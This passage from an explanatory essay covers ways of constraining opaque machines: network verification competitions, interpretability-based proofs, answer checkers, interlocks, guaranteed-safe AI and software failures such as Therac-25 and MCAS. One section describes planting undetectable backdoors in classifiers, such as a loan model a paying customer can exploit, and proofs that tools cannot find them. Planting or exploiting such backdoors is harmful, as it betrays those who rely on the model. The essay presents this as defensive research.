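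Properties of this kind, known as local robustness, are the most common in the competition, but the tools also check others. In some problems, they check whether a network that estimates the size of a database query always gives a larger estimate for a larger query. In others, they check whether predictions for a power grid could break its voltage limits by more than a set tolerance. One set of problems uses controllers with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the tools check whether a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits, rather than just near chosen examples. The three best tools on this set settled all 12 problems.

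A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, related to the networks behind chatbots, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They had to withstand tiny changes, at most one step in 255 for each colour value of each pixel. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 held, but this is weak evidence because the team behind α,β-CROWN, which designed these problems, had already removed the ones for which it could find counterexamples. A tool that always answered "holds" would probably have scored just as well. Transformers are harder partly because they contain operations, such as multiplying two varying numbers, that straight lines approximate badly.

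Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such image classifier that labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove that slight changes to the picture would not affect the correct answer. For changes four times as large, another network trained in the same way had 57.2% accuracy, and the proofs covered 35.5% of the pictures.

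The proofs for language are much more limited. One set of problems concerns questions that a chatbot should recognise, such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. To represent different wordings of a question, the designers generated some and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The tools then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in each box. It did for 418 boxes and failed for 662. But a new wording may fall outside its box, and nobody verified the language model that produces the numbers.

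*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a whole language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's predicted next word, or word fragment, stays the same when the numbers representing the text shift very slightly. The method certified 40% of the samples for shifts of up to 0.002. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor chosen by experiment. In the tests, a factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, some of them wrongly, while a factor of 2 gave no wrong results. Shifts this small probably don't produce the numbers for any other text, so even a strict proof would not cover changing one word.

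The largest language models whose sizes are public have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. They have more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers, for which α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties unproved.

The tools also make mistakes. When a tool reports that a property fails, it must supply an input that violates the property, and the organisers can run the network on that input to check. When a tool reports that a property holds, it supplies no such evidence, so the organisers can discover an error only if another tool finds a violation or they know the answer in advance. In 2026 they marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made no recorded mistakes, although the coding agent Claude Code had written it in two months. The organisers hope eventually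 to require a proof with every answer of "holds". Users could then rely on a small proof checker instead of trusting the tool, as they do in Lean.

### How understanding shortens a proof

The tools in the competition don't use any explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated how much an explanation would help. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

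One way to prove this is to run a network on all 64^4 inputs, nearly 17 million of them. The result is exact and requires no understanding of how the network works. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, so ten numbers would mean more than 10^18 inputs.

Gross and colleagues also worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer gives each item in its input a share of attention and combines the items according to their shares. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies that number to the output.

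This allows shorter proofs. The network combines its inputs by averaging, so a proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if the network gets all the inputs made from 50, 31 and 12 right, and all those made from 50, 31 and 7, it also gets 50, 12, 7, 31 right. Small numbers get little attention, so a still shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst about them.

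| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking quantities that vary together | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its result is less than five percentage points weaker. The proofs in the last two rows take the same amount of work, but one proves twice as much as the other. The difference comes from the problem that made the interval bound loose in the small network above, where the method let two quantities take their worst values at the same time, although they never do so together.

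It is possible to prove something about a network without understanding it, but understanding can make the proof much shorter, or make a short proof establish more. The method assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so its lower bound is valid for any weights. A mistaken explanation therefore can't lead to a false theorem, though a poor one gives a low bound. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better bounds for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

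A researcher who claims to know how a network works can turn the claim into a checking program and see how much the program proves and how much computation it needs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends testing explanations this way, and lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further examples of the method.

It is unclear whether the method will work for large networks. Every explanation leaves small errors that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless someone can show why it doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, the error the proof had to allow for became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.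 They suggest that researchers could, for example, settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

A bound on accuracy is also weaker than a safety property. A network proven to be at least 95.31% accurate could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify which ones.

### Why nobody has a formula for harm

Every property proved so far has an exact specification. "If x is between −2 and 3, then y is at most 5" is a formula about inputs and outputs, and so is each of the ACAS Xu properties. The constraint people most want on a chatbot is that it do no harm, but nobody can yet write that as a formula.

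Even "this picture shows a cat" has no formula, which is one reason people train networks to recognise cats. A substitute is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to a given picture and to every picture that differs from it by no more than a small limit. A person has to supply the right label for the original. If the network labels a picture of a cat "dog", a tool may be able to prove that it will still do so after any change to the pixels within the limit.

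Harm is more difficult because it depends on facts outside the conversation. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. As far as anyone knows, this is harmless. Later a pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. A formula that mentioned only the request and the answer would have to classify both cases the same way, since the text is identical. Großmann adds that people disagree about what is desirable and that their values change over time, partly under the influence of AI.

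Yampolskiy collected more than 30 published descriptions of what controlling or aligning an AI would mean. Most, such as the AI "doing the right thing", are far too vague to prove anything about. One is a formula that defines an AI as aligned with humanity over a set of choices if, whenever humanity ranks one choice at least as high as another, the AI does too. The logic is clear, but somebody has to supply humanity's ranking, and there may not be a consistent one. If three voters rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

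Engineers usually respond by specifying something narrower. The ACAS Xu properties specify which advice would be wrong in particular situations, rather than defining safe flying. Großmann accepts that this can work for narrow tasks, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. But a list of bad events leaves out any that engineers failed to think of. A list of approved actions is safer in that respect, but an approved action can still do harm in unforeseen circumstances.

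Another response is to let a second network supply the missing definition. One set of problems in the 2026 competition is to determine whether a classifier still recognises handwritten digits when they slant. The designers had no formula for naturally slanted digits, so they trained a network to draw them, and the proof covers everything that network can draw within set limits. Somebody could similarly train a network to judge harm and try to prove that a chatbot never produces anything that network rejects. The specification would be exact but opaque, and the proof would guard against harm only as far as the network judged harm correctly.

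The philosophers Gabriel and Keeling, whom Großmann discusses, propose that AI follow principles chosen by a fair process, so that people need not agree on their values first. Großmann thinks this is more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that somebody must then define a fair process. The proposal might settle who decides what counts as harm, but the principles would probably still be in ordinary language, which a proof cannot use.

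All of these difficulties also apply to machines that people understand. If programmers wrote a medical adviser by hand and understood every line, they would still have no formula for harmful advice. The lack of a formula is therefore little support for the claim that opacity is what prevents constraint. It matters more for networks in practice, because people tend to use networks for the tasks they cannot specify. With a handwritten program, a doctor could at least read the rules and object to a bad one.

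In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests avoiding the problem where possible. He argues that people should not assume they must deploy powerful networks directly. They could instead use the networks to write ordinary software and prove that it meets its specification. He mentions a project to verify the messaging app Signal. People can state many of a messaging app's important requirements exactly, and they do not have to prove anything about the network that wrote the code. The approach helps much less with a chatbot, because people want to use the network's own answers.

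## Limits placed outside the machine

People who use a network's answers can check each one before relying on it. They need only a way to recognise a wrong answer, not a proof about the network. If the machine acts instead of answering, engineers can limit what it can physically do, or have a simpler system take over before it does damage.

### Checking one answer at a time

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed checking a program's individual answers rather than the program itself. As defined in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a checker accepts every answer from a program that is correct on every input, and rejects any wrong answer with overwhelming probability. A program can therefore be useful even if it is wrong on many inputs.

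Matrix multiplication is a good example, and it makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The ordinary method of multiplying two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's method takes fewer but is more complicated, so a program that uses it is more likely to contain mistakes. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of whether the answer is right, which takes much less computation than either method.

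Suppose an untrusted program multiplies A by B and returns C:

```
A = 1  2     B = 5  6     C = 19  22
    3  4         7  8         43  51
```

Each number in the product comes from a row of A and a column of B, so the top left number is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The bottom right number should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so C is wrong, but the checker doesn't know that. It picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. Here there are four possible columns:

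| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

For matrices of any size, at least half of the possible columns r expose an error. Suppose C has a wrong number in its fifth column, and only the fifth entry of r can vary. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the two results by different amounts in the row with the wrong number, so the results must differ for at least one of the two values.

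Each round with a new, independently chosen r therefore at least halves the chance of missing an error. After 20 rounds the chance is less than one in a million. For the matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

The bound holds for every wrong C, even one from a program designed to get wrong answers past the checker, provided that the program cannot predict r. If it could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C without affecting the check.

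*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that make the checker's work easier by supplying a witness with each answer, meaning evidence that is easy to check. For example, a program might decide whether a group of people can form two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they dislike. If the answer is yes, the witness is a list of the teams. If it is no, the witness is a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom dislikes the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. Users don't need to know how the program found the ring, or even why every impossible case contains one.

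Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher came to this idea through a mistake in their software library LEDA, which included a program that decides whether a diagram of points and connecting lines can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a diagram that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the program contained a coding error that took Mehlhorn and Näher some days to find. They decided that a program should justify its answers in a way that users can easily check. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms that do so.

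These checks don't depend on where the answer came from, so they work equally well if a neural network guessed the matrix C or the two teams. If every guess is wrong, the checks reject them all and the users have no answer.

### Interlocks and the Simplex architecture

An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds. In a microwave oven, switches in the door cut the power to the part that produces the microwaves, so the oven cannot run with its door open, even if its software commands it to. The interlock works only if the software cannot override the switches. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software instead of hardware interlocks, so the machine lacked this protection.

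Whether a moving machine is in danger depends on its speed, its position and how quickly it can stop. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for such machines. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well, but there is a proof that it can keep the machine safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states. A small switching program hands control to the simple controller before the machine can leave that set.

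Suppose a trolley is heading for a wall. The complex controller might be a neural network that nobody understands, and the simple controller just applies the brakes. The switching program checks the trolley's distance d from the wall and its speed v at regular intervals. If it does nothing at this check, its next chance to act comes at the following one, and the brakes then take a moment to work. Call the total time from this check until the brakes could take effect T. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates as hard as the motor allows, at a rate a, for the whole of that time. The brakes then slow the trolley at a rate b. The switching program can safely leave the complex controller in charge only if

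```
d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)
```

The first two terms are the distance the trolley covers before the brakes take effect, and the last is the distance it needs to stop from its new speed. If the inequality fails at any check, the program must switch at once. The trolley can still stop in time because the inequality held at the previous check and already allowed for the delay. The trolley must also start far enough from the wall.

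At 10 metres per second, with a = 2 and b = 5 metres per second squared, the trolley needs 10 metres to stop. The program has to switch to braking at about 11.4 metres if T is a tenth of a second, and at 25.4 metres if T is a whole second. Waiting until the trolley was 10 metres away would be too late in both cases.

The proof uses only one fact about the complex controller, that it cannot make the trolley accelerate faster than a, and the motor sets that limit. But the proof also depends on the sensors, the brakes and the value of b, which falls if the track is wet. The designers can assume a low b to be safe, but the program will then switch sooner and the trolley will use its better controller less.

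A trolley is easy to protect because it is safe once it has stopped. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its simple controller must be able to fly it. For some machines, nobody has a simple controller that is good enough.

### Envelopes for opaque algorithms

*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) applies the idea of physical limits to opaque algorithms in general. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has pointed out that a dishwasher works well because people have built a closed box around its task. A humanoid robot washing up in a kitchen would face many more situations, and Robbins suggests it might mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

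Robbins argues that people can accept an opaque algorithm without an explanation of its decisions if they put it in a suitable envelope. This requires knowing its training data, its possible inputs, its function, its possible outputs and the boundaries of the situations it will meet. Even if the Go program AlphaGo received live video from all over the world, its output would still be a legal move in Go.

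A more practical example is Cortis, which analyses the sound of emergency calls and outputs "true" if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. A wrong "true" may send an ambulance unnecessarily. Robbins argues that a wrong "false" leaves the caller no worse off than without the machine, but that holds only if the operators remain as alert as before. An operator who already suspected a cardiac arrest might drop the suspicion when the machine output "false", so the envelope's designers have to consider the operator too.

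A machine limited to a few possible outputs can still do harm. A program that examines photographs of moles can output only "malignant" or "not malignant", but a mistaken "not malignant" can lead to a patient's death. Robbins accepts such a program if it works better than dermatologists, and admits that an envelope does not make a machine effective. He does not accept an opaque program that refuses loans, because applicants deserve reasons, which an envelope cannot supply.

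Robbins thought that driverless cars should not be on the roads, because almost anything might happen in front of them. A full envelope would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and he warned that people might rather do without the machine than accept such an envelope. Companies have since run driverless taxis within set areas of some cities, which is a much looser envelope. Robbins also left out general-purpose AI, which he thought was not even on the horizon. Chatbots and agents now accept almost any request, so people can easily control only one part of their envelope, which is what the machine can reach, such as the files it can open.

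### Removing faults without finding them

Robbins wants people to know how a model was trained, but a buyer may have to trust the supplier's account. Suppose a bank pays a company for a program that approves or refuses loans. The company could hide a backdoor in it, so that a customer who pays for the secret can get any loan approved by slightly changing the amount requested. The program would still do well on the bank's tests, because hardly any ordinary application would contain the right change.

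Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a bank that buys a model may be unable to detect a backdoor planted by the supplier. In one theorem, they showed that a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient test that only runs the model will find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most internet users also rely on.

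Another result is that, for two training methods that rely on random choices, no efficient test can tell a model with a backdoor from one without, even with full access to the weights and the training data. This depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

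The result about full access also limits what tools such as α,β-CROWN can prove. Suppose honest training by one of these methods produced models that withstand every small change to their inputs. A fast tool that could prove this would also reveal the backdoor, because it could not prove the same claim about the altered model, for which the claim is false. The theorem therefore implies that no such tool exists for these models.

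People can remove some faults without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with n hours, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then add the two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three runs has about a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong, because the user hardly ever has to run it on x and y directly.

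Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods work on some trained models without access to their weights. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can test on random examples. The buyer must also know that the correct answers roughly follow a certain kind of simple pattern.

If the inputs are random strings of bits and the pattern is a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the buyer can efficiently produce a complete new model that is practically the same no matter what the supplier hid in the old one.

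If the inputs are n numbers spread evenly over a suitable region, the pattern can be linear, meaning that the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The buyer can then correct one answer at a time, and the number of times the model has to run doesn't depend on n. The corrected answer is almost certainly within a chosen distance δ of the clean one, even if the attacker picked the input. For this to work, the supplied model's ordinary answers must usually be accurate to within δ/(20n). With 100 inputs and a δ of 1, for example, that is 1/2,000. Goldwasser and colleagues loosen this requirement when the noise in the correct answers is harmless, and extend the method to polynomials.

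The theorems' only security assumption is about the task, not the model. A buyer can therefore remove the backdoor without knowing how the model works, but must know that loan defaults follow one of these patterns. Nobody has shown that they do, and if they don't, the theorems guarantee nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

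### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for systems that act on the world. Developers would write a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then have to produce a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI.

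The world model lets the specification refer to outcomes, such as collisions, and not just to the advice that a network gives.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The scale for world models runs from having none, through trained simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give strong guarantees.

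The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is a fair answer, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability that a 1,000-step plan is safe is only about 37%.

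Proponents of world models argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's ability to predict might exist only in weights that nobody can read, and a world model made of such weights would be opaque too. The proponents' strongest reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

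People are particularly hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing a wide range of things a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. That seems reasonable for pedestrians near a self-driving car, because their speed is limited. For a chatbot, the list would include misusing harmless advice, and perhaps only a chatbot that gave hardly any advice could be proved safe. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with targets that are easier to specify, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

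Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea in a programme first directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

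In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award to a non-profit that would have developed the machine learning for this. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now depend on.

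Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, adds a political reason: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. It also hopes to certify systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much as Simplex does. Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, and lists as an open question how much the agents can help if they are not reliable or well aligned.

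ARIA has not shown that a gatekeeper would work for a general-purpose AI, though neither reason for the change is evidence that one would fail. The new plan applies the method mainly to software, where the world model can be fairly small.

### When checking is as hard as the task

Every limit of this kind needs something simpler than the machine to detect a bad output before it does damage. Sometimes a checker that is simple enough is too slow. For example, a priority queue is a program that stores items and returns the smallest one on request. Suppose it holds 5, 7 and 9 and returns 7. A simple checker can record that everything still in the queue should be at least 7. When 5 comes out later, the checker detects that the earlier answer was wrong, but somebody may already have used that answer.

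McConnell and colleagues report that this delayed check adds a small, fixed amount of work per request on average, however long the queue is. They also show that any checker that catches every error immediately must do about as much work as the queue itself, and would essentially have to be a second priority queue.

In theory, every deterministic program can supply a witness with its answers without becoming much slower. But the general method requires a proof that the program is correct, which the users of an opaque machine lack. Somebody therefore has to find a more natural witness for each task, and for many tasks nobody has found one.

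If nobody can write a simple checker, a developer can train a second network to check the first. If each network fails once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million. But networks with similar training data may fail on the same cases, and if they always fail together, the second adds nothing. The developer would need evidence that the failures are independent, and a few thousand tests are too few to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate.

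Sometimes people can recognise a bad output only by waiting to see its effects. A drug company can spend years on trials of a molecule that a network proposed, because the molecule does no harm while it stays in the laboratory. But a network that steers a car has to act within a fraction of a second, so engineers must work out beforehand which situations the brakes can still handle.

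## What the record of large software systems shows

Long before neural networks became useful, engineers relied on software too large for any one person to understand. Banks, telephone exchanges and airliners all run on such software, and people usually investigate when it fails badly. Its record therefore shows how well people can constrain machines they only partly understand, and it offers support to both pessimists and optimists.

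### The case for pessimism

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever trust that software. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and did not object to military work.

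Part of Parnas's argument applies to all software. Most older kinds of machine are continuous, meaning that a small change in input causes a small change in output. An engineer who tests a beam under two loads therefore learns something about the loads in between. In a program, changing a single bit can change everything that follows. Computer chips have the same problem, but they mostly consist of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software has far more possible states and little repetition. Programmers can divide it into modules small enough to analyse, but he thought surprises would remain, because nobody can foresee all the conditions that arise when the modules interact.

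He also explained why so much software is nevertheless good enough to use. He wrote that programming is a trial and error craft, and nobody expects a program to work the first time. A company releases it once its testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy the managers, and then keeps correcting it. The armed forces also corrected software after putting it into use. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships to make changes, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

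Nobody could test a missile defence system under realistic conditions, the attacker would choose the decoys, and the war would be over in about an hour, before anyone could correct a program. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted.

This argument predicts only that large software will be unreliable when it has to work the first time, and most software doesn't have to. *Statement on SDI* (1985), in John McCarthy's files, expresses a suspicion that critics like Parnas were thinking wishfully. The United States never built the system Reagan described, so nobody found out who was right.

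After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argues that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly that there is no time to intervene. A nuclear plant is both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so somebody can usually sort out a problem in one department before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Extra safety devices may not prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, because they add more parts that can interact.

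Perrow gave no rate for these accidents, which makes the theory hard to test. He did expect more accidents like Three Mile Island soon. No American power plant has had a meltdown since, although Chernobyl and Fukushima had worse ones. Even if he was too gloomy, his idea of coupling is useful, because people can often loosen the coupling of a system they don't understand, for instance by adding a delay or connecting fewer machines to one another.

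### How three systems failed

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Hospitals had only eleven of these machines. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam safe. The manufacturer, AECL, did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of which it reused from older machines. One person had written the program over several years and left very little documentation.

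Several tasks in the program shared memory without proper coordination, so the outcome could depend on their timing. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Only part of the program registered the correction, so the machine fired a beam of the strength used for making X-rays, without the metal target that normally stands in its path.

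The Therac-20 contained the same error, but its interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt. This is about as close to a controlled experiment as accidents provide, because the two machines were similar and patients died only on the one from which engineers had removed the external safeguards.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It still gave, without justification, a probability of 10^-11 that the computer would select the wrong energy. After accidents in Yakima and Tyler, AECL told the clinics that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner found that fixing each error as it was found did not make the machine safe, and concluded that in complex software "there will always be another bug". In 1987 AECL recalled the machines and made extensive changes, including hardware safeguards.

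MCAS, the software function behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, was much simpler. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Every 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one, and that sensor failed in both crashes (House Transportation Committee, 2020). MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not counteract it.

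Different people knew different things about what MCAS could do. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Yet Shepardson and Freed (2019) report that an international panel found that the documents submitted to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not cover MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". The panel also thought the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, 2019).

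A proof that the code met its specification would not have saved anyone, because MCAS did roughly what Boeing had specified. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push harder than the pilots can pull. Boeing said the design work took more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020). The constraints themselves are easy to state, and engineers could have put them on any function that moves the tail, even one nobody could explain.

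The third failure began with a counting mistake. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs in the core of Windows, where one fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update contained only new patterns for the program to look for, and no code.

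According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of these patterns had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier pattern, including those in the tests, accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. When one of the new patterns specified something for that field, the program tried to read a 21st value, read past the end of the list, and crashed. A separate checker had approved the update because it relied on the same 21-field definition.

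CrowdStrike published this explanation within three weeks, and by then had added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small number of machines. Staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody could explain the crashes, because a few hundred crashed computers would have been reason enough to stop the update. In Perrow's terms, CrowdStrike had tightly coupled millions of computers by updating them together, and it could loosen the coupling without simplifying the program.

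None of these three systems was strictly opaque, because investigators eventually explained every fault. Wiener had worried that people would understand their machines too late, and this happened here. But accidents are a biased sample, since investigators look only at software that has failed.

### Large software that works

The Space Shuttle's software is the usual example of excellence. During launch and landing, four of the Shuttle's computers ran the main program and a fifth ran a backup written by a different company. In *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), the journalist Charles Fishman described the group that maintained the main program. The program's last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had contained one error each, and the last eleven had contained 17 in total. He estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have had about 5,000.

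The group kept a history of every change and every error. A separate team of checkers competed with the programmers to find mistakes. When anyone found one, the group also looked for the weakness in its procedures that had let the mistake through. This work took 260 people and cost about $35 million a year, or more than $80 per line of code. Software caused neither of NASA's two Shuttle losses, which resulted from a failed seal and a piece of falling foam.

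NASA had to postpone the first launch, in April 1981, by two days because the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. Parnas mentioned an incident of this kind as an example of what goes wrong when several computers work at once, and Perrow could have used the delay to illustrate the hazards of adding safety devices.

Airliners provide much more evidence, because there are so many of them. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, was the first airliner whose pilots fly it through digital computers. According to Airbus, aircraft of this generation had fewer than one fatal accident per ten million flights over the past decade. Their software does have faults, and in October 2008 one made a Qantas A330 suddenly pitch down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of the plane's three air-data units had been sending false readings of the same angle that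 misled MCAS. The flight control program had a filter for false readings, but spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get through, and Airbus later redesigned it. Australian investigators knew of no other such case in 28 million hours of flight by the A330 and the related A340.

Operating systems are less reliable but much larger. Linux, which runs most web servers and every Android phone, has about 40 million lines of code. A new version appears every nine or ten weeks, with contributions from around 2,000 people. No one can know all of it. Maintainers look after particular parts and review changes to them, and volunteers and companies try out test versions before each release. Linux servers commonly run for months without crashing. Resisting attack is harder, and the developers identify thousands of possible security flaws every year.

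The practices behind these records require different amounts of understanding. Modular design lets people understand one part at a time, but somebody must still understand each part, and review works only if the reviewer can follow the code. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers must plan for this understanding from the start, because they can analyse a critical system only if it has few components with simple interactions. A spare computer protects against a broken chip whether or not anyone understands the program. Staged release requires only that somebody can recognise a failure and stop the rollout in time.

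Accident investigation lies somewhere in between. Investigators can establish what a machine did from its records, but they need to trace the cause to prevent similar accidents. Leveson's best example of a successful safety programme is one the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average, but in the 54 years to 2017 it lost none that the programme had certified. People in the programme may base safety decisions only on verifiable facts, not on estimates of the probability of a future accident. Submarines are mostly hardware, so this is only indirect evidence about software, but AECL's figure of 10^-11 shows why such a rule might be wise.

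### How long a test would have to run

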